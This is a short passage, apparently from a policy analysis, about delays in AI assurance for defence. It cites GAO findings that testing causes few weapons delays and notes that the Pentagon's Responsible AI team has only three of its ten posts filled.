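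Neither government seems to publish how long AI systems wait for assurance or what they are waiting for, so it is hard to judge how much each cause contributes to the delay. For weapons in general, GAO did not attribute most delays to testing. Cutting testers is therefore a doubtful way to reduce delays, though particular tests could still be wasteful.

CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI team was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy and regulatory barriers. Only three of the team's ten posts are filled, so it will struggle to do either.
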